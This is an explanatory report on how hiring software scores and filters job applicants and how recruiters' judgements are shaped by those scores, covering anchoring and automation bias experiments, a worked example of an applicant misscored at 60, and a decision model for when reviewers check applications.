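# Human override of algorithmic scores in hiring: anchoring, automation bias and the design of review

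## How a score reaches a recruiter and what happens if nobody acts

Employers that receive more job applications than their staff can read often have software score or rank the applicants before a recruiter or manager chooses among them. That person can usually depart from the software's result. The departure is an override if it takes effect, for example when an applicant with a poor score gets an interview. How much the power to override protects applicants depends on how people judge an application when they can already see its score, and on what the software does with the application while nobody is reviewing it.

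### From application to rejection email

The central software is the applicant tracking system, a database an employer uses to advertise jobs, collect applications and record each applicant's stage. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, describes a typical path in *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026). An applicant submits a CV or answers a chatbot's questions. The system analyses the application for certain words, skills or qualifications, and scores, ranks or filters it accordingly. Applicants with high scores may go on to an interview with the hiring manager. Those below a set threshold may be rejected before any recruiter can look at their applications.

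Some employers first use a cruder screen of yes-or-no questions about essential requirements, such as the legal right to work in the country. The ICO's *Key findings* on automated recruitment calls these "kill questions"; software vendors call them "knockout questions". The State of Tennessee automatically rejects anyone who answers "No" to its question about minimum qualifications. Applicants who answer "Yes" automatically get an email saying that they qualify, but a recruiter checks only afterwards, so some later get a second email saying that they don't.

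Scoring is less clear-cut than a knockout question. Dayforce, which sells software for personnel departments, explains in *How Candidate Grades Are Determined* that its system matches keywords in the application against the job description and compares the candidate's total work history with that of earlier candidates. Recruiters often influence the result too, because they set how heavily each requirement counts. Some products show the result as a number and others as a letter. In Workday's *Concept: HiredScore Grades*, a page of the manual for one widely sold tool, an A means that the candidate meets or exceeds the basic requirements and a D means that the candidate doesn't meet them. Applicants who send no CV, or send one in a format the software can't process, get no grade and so have no obvious place in a list sorted by grade.

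The recruiter then sees a list of candidates with a score or grade next to each name. In a help page for the same product, *How Does HiredScore Assign Grades to Candidates?*, Lovenberg recommends sorting the list by grade and starting at the top. Workday also tells recruiters that someone with a C or a D might still be a great fit, and gives the example of an engineer with a lesser degree and fewer years of more relevant experience. A recruiter who sorts by grade would have to read down to the Cs and Ds to find that engineer.

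The last step is the rejection message, usually a template that the system sends automatically. Employers can often delay it. According to softgarden's *How can I control when automatic rejection emails are sent to applicants?*, an administrator enters the delay as a number of working days. CareerPlug, another vendor, advises customers to watch whom their screening questions disqualify, and to adjust the questions, before turning on automatic rejection.

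### One applicant with a score of 60

The rest of this report uses an invented example in which an employer receives 200 applications for one job. The employer's software scores each applicant from 0 to 100 and shows the recruiter a list ranked from highest to lowest. The employer has set a cut-off of 70, and anyone below it is automatically rejected after seven days unless somebody acts first.

One applicant scores 60 because the software misread a career gap. She worked for nine years, took two years off and went back to work three years ago, but the software counted only the last three years. With all twelve years of experience counted, she would score above the cut-off. Her CV gives all the dates, so a recruiter who opened it could spot the mistake quickly.

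Some employers penalise employment gaps on purpose. For *Hidden Workers* (2021), Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture surveyed 2,275 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany in early 2020. Among those whose systems ranked or filtered applicants, 48% said they filtered out candidates for middle-skills jobs over gaps of more than six months. The survey is old. A deliberate rule differs from a misreading, but either way the recruiter never sees the application.

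### Score, rank, recommendation, filter

People say "the AI screened them" about four quite different outputs, which leave very different amounts of work to the recruiter.

| Output | What the software produces | For this applicant | What remains for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | A number or grade for one applicant | 60 out of 100 | Working out what a 60 means and what to do about it |
| Rank | A position relative to everyone else | 90th of 200, say | Deciding how far down to read |
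| Recommendation | A proposed action | "Do not advance" | Agreeing or disagreeing |
| Automatic filter | An action that takes effect | Rejection on day seven | Stepping in beforehand, if the software allows it |

A rank carries different information from a score. It depends on who else applied, so a score of 60 could rank first in a weak field. It also hides the gaps between scores, since the 50th and 51st applicants may be one point apart or twenty. A rank mainly affects the order in which a recruiter reads applications, which matters a great deal when the recruiter runs out of time. Labels blur the line between a score and a recommendation. A system that turns every score under 70 into a red mark adds no information, but the mark looks much more like advice to reject than the score does.

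A filter can be a knockout question or a cut-off on a score. A knockout question enforces a fixed rule, and the ICO doesn't count the outcome as a "decision" because the system evaluates nothing about the candidate. A cut-off filters candidates using an estimate, which can be wrong in ways the employer never chose. In the hypothetical example, no one at the employer decided that two years away from work should cancel the nine years before them.

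An employer may use the same score as one input among others, as a cut-off, to order the list of applicants, or in several of these ways. TechTarget's *AI hiring needs a decision trail* urges companies to record which use they made of it. Applicants cannot easily find this out themselves. Most of the privacy notices that the ICO reviewed were too general to explain properly how employers were using candidates' data.

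### Default score and default action

A default score is a number, grade or rank that the software shows for every applicant without the reviewer asking for it. For example, once an employer has set up the feature, Dayforce automatically grades external candidates when they apply, according to *View Candidate Grades*. It hides the grades of New York City residents to comply with legal requirements there. A default action is what happens to an applicant if nobody acts. In the example, the default score is the 60 on the recruiter's screen and the default action is the rejection on day seven.

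An employer may show scores and leave every application open until someone deals with it. A time limit can also operate without scores. *How do I Reject an applicant?* explains that an application on the recruitment site Wellfound expires after two weeks of inactivity and the applicant gets an email. The hiring platform JOIN offers a similar timer for candidates still waiting in screening. Its help page, *Auto-rejection for candidates in screening*, describes two features that matter for override. The timer stays off until the employer turns it on for a particular pipeline, and a recruiter can see a scheduled rejection and cancel it before it goes out.

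Both of those timers depend only on elapsed time. The hypothetical employer's timer is tied to a score. That arrangement is invented, but it is a small step from existing practice, since threshold rejections, delayed emails and cancellable rejections all exist already.

When nobody acts, an applicant can also be left without a reply. Fortune (2025), citing one hiring platform, reported that more than 14 million applications were completely ignored in a single quarter of 2024. Silence may feel much like rejection to the applicant, but it leaves the application open if a recruiter has second thoughts, whereas a formal rejection may not. On Wellfound, for instance, a rejected candidate can no longer contact the company.

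Sometimes the recruiter doesn't know what the default action is. In an older case, Kayser-Bril found in *LinkedIn automatically rates “out-of-country” candidates as “not fit” in job applications* that LinkedIn's recruiting service rated applicants from another country "not a fit" and moved their applications into something like a spam folder. LinkedIn didn't tell recruiters about the feature, and they had to find a setting to turn it off. While it stayed on, a recruiter willing to hire from abroad had no particular reason to look for those applicants. LinkedIn responded that it was changing how some of its location features worked for jobs in the EU.

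### How common this is

Most figures on hiring software come from companies that sell it. The official figure covers AI use in general. Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, found that 20% of EU businesses with ten or more employees used some form of AI in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. That includes making images and analysing text for any purpose, so it is weak evidence about hiring.

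The best independent evidence on hiring itself is qualitative. For *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were likely relying on solely automated decisions. These employers volunteered, so "many" can't reliably be turned into a percentage. The ICO also reports a finding by the Institute of Student Employers, a membership body for firms that recruit students and graduates, that 70% of employers expect to use more AI and automation in recruitment over the next five years. Employers' forecasts of their own behaviour are weaker evidence than a count of what they do.

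Vendors report much higher use. Greenhouse, which sells an applicant tracking system, surveyed more than 1,300 recruiters for a report in autumn 2026, and TechRadar's *'No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people'* reports that 79% of hirers use AI. Greenhouse's chief executive also said that only five in 100 applications reach an interview and proposed AI voice interviews for every applicant as the fix, so the company has an interest in the problem looking large. The 79% needn't conflict with Eurostat's 20%, because Eurostat counts businesses, including many that rarely hire, while Greenhouse surveyed recruiters.

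In a survey of 1,000 UK HR and talent professionals by Zinc, which sells background checks, 37% said they automated rejections entirely. The ICO cites this result in *Meaningful human involvement*. Automatic rejection seems at odds with what toolmakers intend. Most of the tools that the ICO audited for *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) provided only indicative grades or fit scores for a human recruiter to consider, and the auditors warned against rejecting people on those scores alone.

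The invented employer's 200 applications are an ordinary number. The average opening drew about 242 in 2025, nearly triple the 2017 figure, according to Greenhouse data in IT Brew's *How to ensure AI tools aren’t filtering out good IT candidates*. The size of that increase is less certain than the 2025 average. It implies a little over 80 applications per job in 2017, whereas *Hidden Workers* puts the average for corporate jobs at 250 by the end of that decade. The two presumably cover different employers. A recruiting manager at the cybersecurity company Huntress told IT Brew that she receives between 600 and more than 2,000 applications per role. Even at three minutes each, 200 applications take ten hours to read.

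It is much harder to find out how many good applicants fall below the line. In *Hidden Workers*, 88% of employers with such systems said that their process screened out people who could do a high-skills job, and 94% said so of middle-skills jobs. But those totals include employers who answered "sometimes", and almost any process sometimes loses a good candidate. The consultancy West Monroe ran a more useful test. According to IT Brew, the firm used an AI tool for finding candidates alongside its own manual selection for six months, found that the tool left out people its reviewers preferred, and had the vendor adjust it. Even that test shows only that the tool and the reviewers disagreed, not which was right.

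### Who made the decision

An article in the trade magazine Chief Talent Officer describes a hypothetical job with 600 applicants. The software ranks them and removes 450 from the hiring manager's queue. The manager reviews the other 150, interviews eight and makes an offer. The manager chose whom to hire, but the only human choices affecting the 450 were made when someone set up the software. If the software removed the same proportion of the invented recruiter's 200 applicants, the recruiter would choose among 50 and never consider the other 150, including the applicant who scored 60.

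The same article describes how an employer can end up rejecting applicants automatically without anyone planning it. A tool starts by summarising CVs and later ranks them. Someone adds a cut-off because there are too many CVs to read, and later the cut-off starts triggering rejection emails. The author presents this as a typical history and documents no particular company, but it is plausible because each step is a small change of settings.

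This result doesn't require automatic rejection. Most employers told the ICO that their tools only supported human decisions, because managers selected candidates by hand from scores on a dashboard. The ICO often saw evidence that those managers were unlikely to review low scorers. In one of its case studies, a manager sees each candidate's full answers and a red, amber or green mark, and has been trained to review everyone. The manager concentrates on the greens and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated, even though a human clicked the button each time.

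An overworked recruiter without any scores would also leave applications unread. Lovenberg points out that the alternative to sorting by grade is often sorting by something arbitrary, such as the date of application or the candidate's name. A decent score may well be better than alphabetical order for deciding whom to read first when time is limited, but that is a weaker argument for rejecting people whose applications nobody read.

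Two questions remain for the applicant with the 60. If the recruiter does open her application, will the score beside her name influence the recruiter's judgement more than it should, an effect psychologists call anchoring? And if the recruiter concludes that the score is wrong, can it be undone before the seventh day, and how much effort would that take?

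## What anchoring is and how to tell it from sensible use of a score

A recruiter who opens the application of the woman who scored 60 sees that number before reading her CV. If the recruiter then rates her lower than they would have without the score, that may be a mistake or good sense. A score is evidence, and a recruiter who ignored all evidence from other people would judge badly. Anchoring is only the part of the score's influence that goes beyond what its information justifies. To identify it, we need some idea of how informative the score was.

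### A number worth nothing

The best-known anchoring experiment avoids that difficulty by using numbers that have no bearing on the answer. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman reported that they spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. The participants then gave their own estimates. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65.

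A gap of 55 points between the two wheel numbers produced a gap of 20 points between the estimates, or 0.36 of a point for each point on the wheel. The whole shift was anchoring, because the wheel numbers carried no information about the United Nations and should have had no influence on the estimates.

The influence of a hiring score is harder to assess because the score usually carries some information. People also respond more to numbers that seem relevant. *Debias Human Judgment with a Common Decision Bias* (Shu, 2018), a doctoral dissertation on hiring, describes an experiment by Glöckner and Englich in which people chose criminal sentences. An expert's judgement moved the sentences further than a layperson's judgement of an unrelated case did. Some of that extra movement is presumably reasonable, since an expert is more likely to be right. The wheel experiment shows that a number can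 sway people for no good reason, but an employer can't use it to work out how much of a recruiter's response to a score is unjustified.

### Why people stay near a number

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment. People start from the number they have seen, move towards values that seem more plausible, and stop too early. The recruiter would start at 60, add a few points for the applicant's degree and a few more for her management experience, and stop at perhaps 68 because that no longer looks wrong. On this account, the recruiter may have understood the CV well but not moved far enough from the score. A recruiter with a reason to distrust the score should therefore keep adjusting for longer.

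This has problems as a complete explanation. Strack and Mussweiler, whose work Shu reviews, argued that people have a reason to adjust only when the anchor falls outside the range they find plausible. But plausible anchors influence people too, and 60 is a plausible score for most applicants. Mussweiler and Englich also produced anchoring with subliminal numbers, which people could not have consciously adjusted from.

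Strack and Mussweiler instead proposed selective availability. When people consider whether the anchor might be correct, they look for facts that fit it, and those facts then come to mind most easily when they make their own estimate. A recruiter who reads the CV while wondering whether the applicant is a 60 will notice a two-year gap but may pass quickly over the nine years of work before it. The distortion happens during the reading, so reading more slowly may not remove it. Forming an opinion before seeing the score should help more, which is one argument for showing the score later.

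Bahník and Strack tested this idea by asking people whether New York's average annual temperature was above or below 102 °F, then asking them to estimate the average temperature in a particular season. The implausibly high anchor raised estimates for winter to 35.1 °F, against 29.5 °F in a control group, but did not raise estimates for summer. A low anchor of −4 °F did the reverse, lowering summer estimates from 82.7 °F to 78.4 °F and leaving winter estimates about the same. Their explanation was that 102 °F makes people think of hot days, which they would think of anyway when estimating summer temperatures. If the same holds in hiring, a low score should most distort the judgement of a recruiter who would otherwise have looked for strengths, and have less effect on one who always starts with the weaknesses. This is an extrapolation from temperature estimates, so it is tentative.

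Selective availability also predicts that an anchor should have less effect when it concerns a different attribute from the one being judged. Strack and Mussweiler found that a number for the width of the Brandenburg Gate had a large effect on estimates of its width but only a small effect on estimates of its height. By the same logic, a low score for experience should distort a recruiter's view of an applicant's experience more than the recruiter's view of her French. But Mochon and Frederick later found that a question about the price of a satellite navigation device moved estimates of a camera's price about as much as a question about the camera itself. Selective availability has difficulty explaining this result, because a question about a navigation device gives people little reason to think of facts about cameras.

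The two explanations differ on whether the source of a number matters. If people adjust from a starting point, they should adjust less when they trust the source. If the number only prompts them to look for facts that match it, the source needn't matter, since a random number can prompt the same search. Some researchers add a third possibility, that people who lack the time or motivation to think take the number as a hint. That comes close to ordinary trust in the score, which is one reason anchoring is hard to tell from reliance in practice. Shu concludes that no single theory explains all the results, which seems right.

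### How much weight a score deserves

An employer doesn't need to settle the psychology to ask whether a recruiter moved too far. Researchers measure the movement as the weight on advice, the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A weight on advice of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. Suppose the recruiter reads the CV with the score hidden and rates the applicant 80, then sees the score of 60 and settles on 65. The weight on advice is (65 − 80) ÷ (60 − 80), or 0.75. If the recruiter applies the employer's cut-off of 70 to this final rating, the applicant is rejected.

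Whether 0.75 is too much depends on how accurate the recruiter and the software are. Suppose that a thorough assessment would give each applicant a true rating, and that neither the recruiter nor the software is too generous or too harsh on average. The recruiter's errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, so roughly two thirds of the recruiter's ratings fall within 10 points of the truth. The software's errors have a standard deviation of 20 points. These figures are invented, and a real employer would have to estimate them.

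If w is the weight on the score, the error in the final rating is (1 − w) times the recruiter's error plus w times the software's error. When the two errors are independent, the variance of the combined error (the square of its standard deviation) is:

(1 − w)² × 10² + w² × 20²

This is smallest when w = 10² ÷ (10² + 20²) = 100 ÷ 500 = 0.2. The recruiter should therefore move a fifth of the way from 80 to 60, to a rating of 76, and the applicant passes.

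| Weight on the score | Final rating | Standard deviation of the error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 10.0 | Passes |
| 0.2 | 76 | 8.9 | Passes |
| 0.5 | 70 | 11.2 | Just passes |
| 0.75 | 65 | 15.2 | Rejected |
| 1 | 60 | 20.0 | Rejected |

Even this rather poor score improves the rating if the recruiter gives it a little weight. But a recruiter who gives it a weight of 0.75 would do better to ignore it. That weight would be best only if the software's errors had a standard deviation of about 5.8, which would make the software considerably more accurate than the recruiter.

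Independent errors are a generous assumption. The recruiter and the software are reading the same CV, and if the applicant has exaggerated her achievements, both will probably rate her too highly. Write r and s for the standard deviations of the recruiter's and the software's errors, and c for the correlation between those errors. The formula becomes:

best weight = (r² − c × r × s) ÷ (r² + s² − 2 × c × r × s)

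With a correlation of 0.3, the best weight is (100 − 60) ÷ (500 − 120), or about 0.11, and the final rating should be about 78. With a correlation of 0.5, the best weight falls to zero, because the score is less accurate than the recruiter and shares too much of the recruiter's error.

All this applies only to a recruiter who doesn't know why the score is low. If the recruiter notices that the software counted three years of experience instead of twelve, the 60 is a known mistake rather than an estimate with an ordinary margin of error, and it is sensible to disregard it.

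You also can't tell from the weight alone why it is too high. The recruiter who ended at 65 may have been anchored, or may wrongly believe that the software is very accurate. Correcting that belief would fix the error it causes but might leave any anchoring unchanged. A recruiter who barely read the CV because a score was available would also end up near 60.

In ordinary use an employer can't calculate the weight, because a default score appears before the recruiter has formed an opinion, leaving no first estimate to put into the formula. Experimenters avoid this problem by comparing people who saw a number with similar people who didn't.

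### Shu's experiment with personality scores

Shu made such a comparison in a hiring task. Because anchoring is so hard to prevent, Shu wanted to know whether a reasonably good anchor could improve people's predictions.

Shu recruited 1,400 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and kept 1,234 after removing incomplete or careless responses. Each participant saw the personality scores of 40 real employees on five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, openness, emotional stability and conscientiousness. Participants predicted how likely each employee was to engage in misconduct at work, such as theft, absenteeism or deliberately sloppy work, on a scale from 0 (very likely) to 100 (very unlikely). Shu could check these predictions against a measure of the employees' actual misconduct, and offered a one-dollar bonus to the most accurate quarter of participants.

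A control group of 189 people worked from the personality scores alone. The other 1,045 also saw a predicted rating for each employee, which served as the anchor. They first said whether it was too high, too low or about right, and then gave their own rating. Shu deliberately used an imperfect method to calculate the anchors, giving all five traits equal weight. Participants could improve on it because Shu had told everyone that agreeableness, emotional stability and especially conscientiousness were better guides than the other two traits.

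On one sample screen, the anchor could look far off. An employee called Mark scored 99.6 for openness and 84.9 for extraversion, but 29.1 for emotional stability and 15.7 for conscientiousness. His anchor was 64.8, and anyone who took the advice about conscientiousness seriously had good reason to choose a lower number.

| | No anchor | Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Mean distance between ratings and anchors, in points | 17.49 | 10.14 |
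| Correlation between ratings and anchors | .68 | .87 |
| Accuracy (correlation with the misconduct measure) | .38 | .41 |
| Consistency in using the personality scores | .89 | .94 |
| Share of the weight given to conscientiousness | .46 | .30 |

Shu also measured how far the control group's judgments were from the anchors they would have seen. The correlation was .68 even though this group never saw the anchors, because both the judgments and the anchors were based on the same five traits. So if an employer finds that recruiters mostly agree with the software, that doesn't show that the software influenced them. In this experiment, the influence is the difference between .68 and the correlation of .87 among people who saw the anchors.

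The anchored participants moved closer to the anchors and applied the traits more consistently. Their accuracy improved by a small but statistically significant amount (p = .02). They also gave more weight to extraversion and openness, as expected if they were moving towards a formula that weights all traits equally.

Shu varied two features of the anchors, one of which was precision. Half of the anchored participants saw precise numbers such as 64.8, and half saw numbers rounded to the nearest ten. Janiszewski and Uy had earlier found that people stay closer to a price of $4,998 than to one of $5,000, apparently because a precise number makes them adjust in smaller steps. Shu found the same effect, but participants stayed only about 0.6 of a point closer to precise anchors on the 100-point scale, and the correlation between ratings and anchors didn't change. On this evidence, an employer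 would gain little by rounding a score of 64.8 to 60, though the same can't be said of broad bands.

The source label had even less effect on how far people moved. Shu told some participants that the anchors came from a formula, others that they came from a professional assessor, and others that they came from a statistical model of an expert's judgement. The numbers were the same apart from rounding. Shu expected people to follow the expert most closely, but the label made no measurable difference to their distance from the anchors. This fits selective availability somewhat better than insufficient adjustment. The label did change how people described their own behaviour. Those told that the anchors came from a formula rated them as more important, and reported using them more, than those told that they came from an expert. Recruiters' own reports are evidently a poor guide to whether a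 score influenced them.

The anchor's label and its precision did interact in one respect. Among people who saw precise anchors, those told the anchor came from an expert were less accurate than those told it came from a formula (.39 against .43). Shu hadn't predicted this, and the result would need replicating before anyone based a policy on it.

People with more hiring experience stayed slightly further from the anchors (the correlation was only .12), but they were also slightly less accurate. Most participants had little experience, and the average was 1.92 on a five-point scale. Previous studies of estate agents and lawyers had mostly found that experts are about as easily anchored as anyone else.

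About 64% of the anchored participants made more accurate predictions than the anchors themselves. In this group, those who departed further from the anchors beat them by more (a correlation of .38), while among the rest, larger departures went with worse results (−.43). Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because someone who copies the anchors can't do much better or worse than they do. Still, the pattern suggests that departing from a score is neither good nor bad in itself. Across all the anchored participants, distance from the anchors had almost no relationship with accuracy (−.02).

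### Was it anchoring?

Shu calls the result a successful demonstration of anchoring. The argument for that name is that the anchors added no facts. Every anchor was a simple combination of five numbers already on the screen, so someone who knew the right weights and calculated perfectly would not have needed it.

The anchors did save people some arithmetic, though. Combining five traits in the same way 40 times is tedious, and people do it erratically, so a number that combines them consistently can be useful even if it contains no new information. In an older experiment that Shu describes, Peterson and Pitz gave 20 business students predictions from a statistical model of the students' own earlier judgements about baseball results. Although the model was based only on those judgements, the students' total error fell from 195.05 to 174.9 when they had its predictions. The model alone did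 better, at 162.65. It would be strange to call the students irrational for using predictions that applied their own judgement more consistently than they did.

Shu's figures allow a rough check of whether participants moved too far toward the anchors. The anchored group's mean distance from the anchors was 42% smaller than the control group's. If everyone had moved the same share of the way from their own judgement to the anchor, that share would be 0.42. The anchored participants averaged .41 for accuracy and beat the anchors by an average of .03, so the anchors' accuracy must have been about .38, the same as the control group's. When two estimates are equally accurate, the formula above gives a best weight of one half, whatever the correlation between their errors, so a share of 0.42 isn't excessive by that standard.

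This calculation is rough. It treats correlations as if they measured errors in points, and it groups together people who should have given the anchors very different weights. But both the calculation and the improvement in accuracy suggest that the average participant gave the anchors about the right weight.

Other features of the experiment make its results hard to apply to a recruiter's screen. The sample screen for the formula group described such estimates as "highly accurate", which is a good reason to follow them. Participants also had to compare every case with its anchor before answering, whereas recruiters using applicant tracking systems don't usually have to say whether a score is too high or too low. That may matter, because Wilson and colleagues found that glancing at a number, for instance to count its digits, didn't produce anchoring, but paying closer attention to it did.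 A default score that the recruiter barely looks at could have less effect than Shu's anchors.

Shu excluded 144 people whose ratings too often contradicted their own verdicts on the anchors. Calling an anchor about right and then giving a rating five or more points away from it counted as a contradiction. This is a sensible test of carelessness, but the control group gave no verdicts and so couldn't fail it. Its careless members stayed in unless they failed another check. The exclusions could therefore explain part of the small difference in accuracy, and they may also have made the anchored group's ratings look closer to the anchors.

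The finding that a visible number changed people's ratings still holds, and the difference of more than seven points in mean distance is large. But Shu's design can't show how much of that difference was anchoring in the strict sense and how much was sensible use of the number.

Much of a recruiter's movement towards a score can be sensible when the score brings in facts that the recruiter doesn't have. In one experiment in *Better Together* (2025), some recruiters saw only CVs, while others also saw a report from an AI-conducted interview. Candidates shortlisted with the report were considerably more likely to pass a final interview, whose interviewers didn't know whether the report had been used. Among finalists without a top CV score, 62% of those chosen with the report reached at least a middling level on all three technical skills, compared with 32% of those chosen from CVs alone. The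 recruiters with the report weren't anchoring when they moved towards the software's output, because it gave them useful information that the CVs didn't.

### Experiments with wrong scores

A better test would give recruiters the same CV and randomly assign each to see a score of 60, a score of 80 or no score. The difference between the first two groups' mean ratings, divided by 20, is the average weight they gave the score. The applicant's quality can't explain the difference, because the CV is the same and the scores are assigned at random.

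That measures the score's total influence. To isolate anchoring, the experimenter must also know how much influence was justified. One way is to tell recruiters that a coin chose the number, so that the right weight is zero. But this makes the task artificial, and recruiters may dismiss a number they would have taken seriously at work. A more realistic version would use a score that is usually informative, tell recruiters truthfully how accurate it is, and plant a few wrong scores among the right ones. The experimenter could then compare the weight recruiters gave the score with the best weight.

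Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022), in *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?*, ran an experiment with some of these features on 694 French professionals who recruit staff. They showed the participants an advertisement for a human resources manager and two CVs, one of which clearly fitted the job better. A control group saw no recommendation. The others saw one from either an algorithm or the head of a recruitment agency, which favoured either the right or the wrong candidate. The participants then chose a candidate and rated both out of ten.

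Without a recommendation, 64.2% of participants put the better candidate first, and that candidate led by about half a point on average. When the algorithm recommended the weaker candidate, 55.4% put that candidate first, and the weaker candidate led on average. Correct algorithmic advice made no clear difference, perhaps because it matched what most recruiters already thought. The same wrong advice from the human expert had a smaller effect, too small to distinguish from chance. Yet participants rated the algorithm's advice less trustworthy than the expert's.

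This study is much closer than Shu's experiment to the situation of the applicant with the 60. The CVs contained the information needed to spot the mistake, and professionals who had read them still moved towards a wrong answer. However, the study doesn't isolate anchoring. The recruiters didn't know how accurate the algorithm was, so some may have trusted it more than it deserved. They received the advice together with the CVs, so there is no first estimate from which to calculate how much weight they gave it. Two CVs for one job are also very different from a ranked list of 200.

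Other hiring experiments with faulty outputs address related questions. In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) let 260 online participants edit applicants' scores and found that they made more changes when the scores were biased. Because every participant saw scores, there was no unaided group to show how strongly the scores influenced judgement. *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025) reports an experiment in which simulated AI recommendations favoured candidates of particular races, so it is more useful for studying discrimination than for separating anchoring from trust.

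Another difficulty is that participants in the experiment behind *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* knew that a wrong decision would have no real consequences, which may have limited their effort. Recruiters have more reason to be careful, but they also have more applications to get through.

Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux describe their recruiters' behaviour as typical of automation bias, which is relying on an automated output instead of checking for oneself. Their data can't distinguish this from anchoring, because a recruiter who studied both CVs and was swayed by the algorithm's choice would have given the same answer as one who saw the recommendation and stopped comparing.

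## Automation bias: why reviewers stop checking

Automation bias can lead a recruiter to wrongly reject the applicant who scored 60. The recruiter sees the 60, assumes the software scored the CV correctly, and moves on to the next name without checking. An anchored recruiter does read the CV but keeps their own rating too close to 60, so the applicant still falls below the cut-off of 70. Opening the CV would probably be enough for the first recruiter to spot the mistake, but the anchored recruiter needs a different remedy, having already read it.

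The term "automation bias" comes from research on aircraft cockpits. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, used it for the errors people make when they treat an automated cue as a shortcut instead of seeking and weighing information themselves. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a policy report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses it more loosely for any tendency to rely too much on AI. Under that definition, a recruiter anchored by an AI's score also has automation bias, so an employer can no longer tell from the term what went wrong.

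### Commission and omission errors

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong output despite available information that contradicts it. The recruiter makes this error if he or she rejects the applicant because of her score of 60, when her CV shows twelve years of experience.

A reviewer makes an omission error when they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. Suppose a job requires a professional licence, and the software puts a warning beside applicants whose licence has expired. It fails to flag one applicant, who scored 85 and whose CV shows that his licence expired last March. Without the software, the recruiter would have checked the date, but they see no warning and invite him to an interview.

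An employer is much more likely to find out about the expired licence than about the wrongly rejected applicant. Somebody will probably ask to see the licence before the man starts work. Nobody interviews the woman who scored 60, so nothing reveals the mistake.

In *Automation*, a research report for NASA, Skitka defines a commission error as following the computer despite contradicting information, whether people never look at that information or see it and follow the computer anyway. Only the first is a failure to check. In the second case, people may trust the computer too much or doubt their own reading.

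### Pilots and gauges

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes trials in which pilots made simulated flights. During one flight, the alert system gave a false warning of an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, even though the experimenters had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. The magazine suggests that the pilots may have doubted themselves rather than trusted the computer, because a pilot who hasn't been following events closely may feel unable to contradict an alarm.

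Those trials had no comparison group without the alert system. Skitka included an unaided group in an experiment with 80 undergraduates, who kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick while also watching a map and several gauges. The other half had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges were always right.

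Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions; 23% of them followed all six, and only one student followed none.

The aided students still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 events against 84 for the others. Relying on the aid was therefore reasonable on average, even though it caused nearly all the missed events. The students guessed that the aid was about 82% reliable, when the true figure was 94%, so people can evidently underrate a system and still rely on it to decide when to check the gauges.

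A recruiter has more time to check than the students did. The gauges returned to normal after ten seconds, so a student who was busy with the joystick lost the chance to respond. A CV remains available, and the recruiter in the invented example has seven days to open it.

### Recording what reviewers open

To tell an anchored recruiter from one who never checked, an employer or experimenter needs a record of what each of them read.

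Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) kept such a record in *Check the box!*. Their 93 participants, 90% of them full-time students, used a dashboard that rated ten applicants for each of two jobs, and chose the best five for each. The researchers planted three errors in each set. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement, and it underrated one because it didn't recognise the academic title "Magister". The underrated applicant was in much the same position as the woman with the 60. Participants could find the errors only by opening the applicants' individual pages.

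Participants who spent longer on those pages chose more of the suitable applicants, with a correlation of .39 for the first job and .35 for the second. The strongest correlation, .49, was with the number of detailed pages participants visited during the first task. These correlations don't prove that checking caused the better choices, because careful people may both check more and judge better. But they are consistent with that explanation, since participants could find the errors only by opening the pages.

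A record of which pages a recruiter opened, and for how long, can show that they didn't check a score, but it is weaker evidence that they did. A recruiter can spend three minutes on a CV looking for reasons why the applicant scored 60, without considering whether the score is right.

### When checking isn't worth the effort

Not checking can also be sensible. Employers buy scoring software partly to save reading time, and a recruiter who rechecked every score would save none. In the 2022 working paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua modelled the recruiter's choice mathematically and concluded that more accurate software can lead to less accurate final decisions.

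In the model, each applicant is either suitable or unsuitable. Assume for simplicity that half are suitable. The software gives the recruiter a signal s between 0 and 1, and high signals are more common among suitable applicants. How much more common depends on the signal's precision, a. The probability density of s is:

- for a suitable applicant, a × s^(a−1)
- for an unsuitable applicant, a × (1 − s)^(a−1)

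When a = 1, both expressions equal 1, so every signal is equally likely for everyone and the software is useless. As a increases, the signals for suitable applicants bunch near 1 and those for unsuitable applicants bunch near 0.

The recruiter then works out the posterior, which is the probability that the applicant is suitable given the signal. With half the applicants suitable, Bayes' rule gives:

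posterior = s^(a−1) ÷ [s^(a−1) + (1 − s)^(a−1)]

The recruiter's payoff is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. Checking the application always reveals the truth but reduces the payoff by C, to 1 − C. Following the signal carries no such reduction, but it is right only with probability equal to the posterior or 1 minus the posterior, whichever is larger. The recruiter therefore checks only when the posterior lies between C and 1 − C. Dell'Acqua keeps C below one half because above that nobody would ever check.

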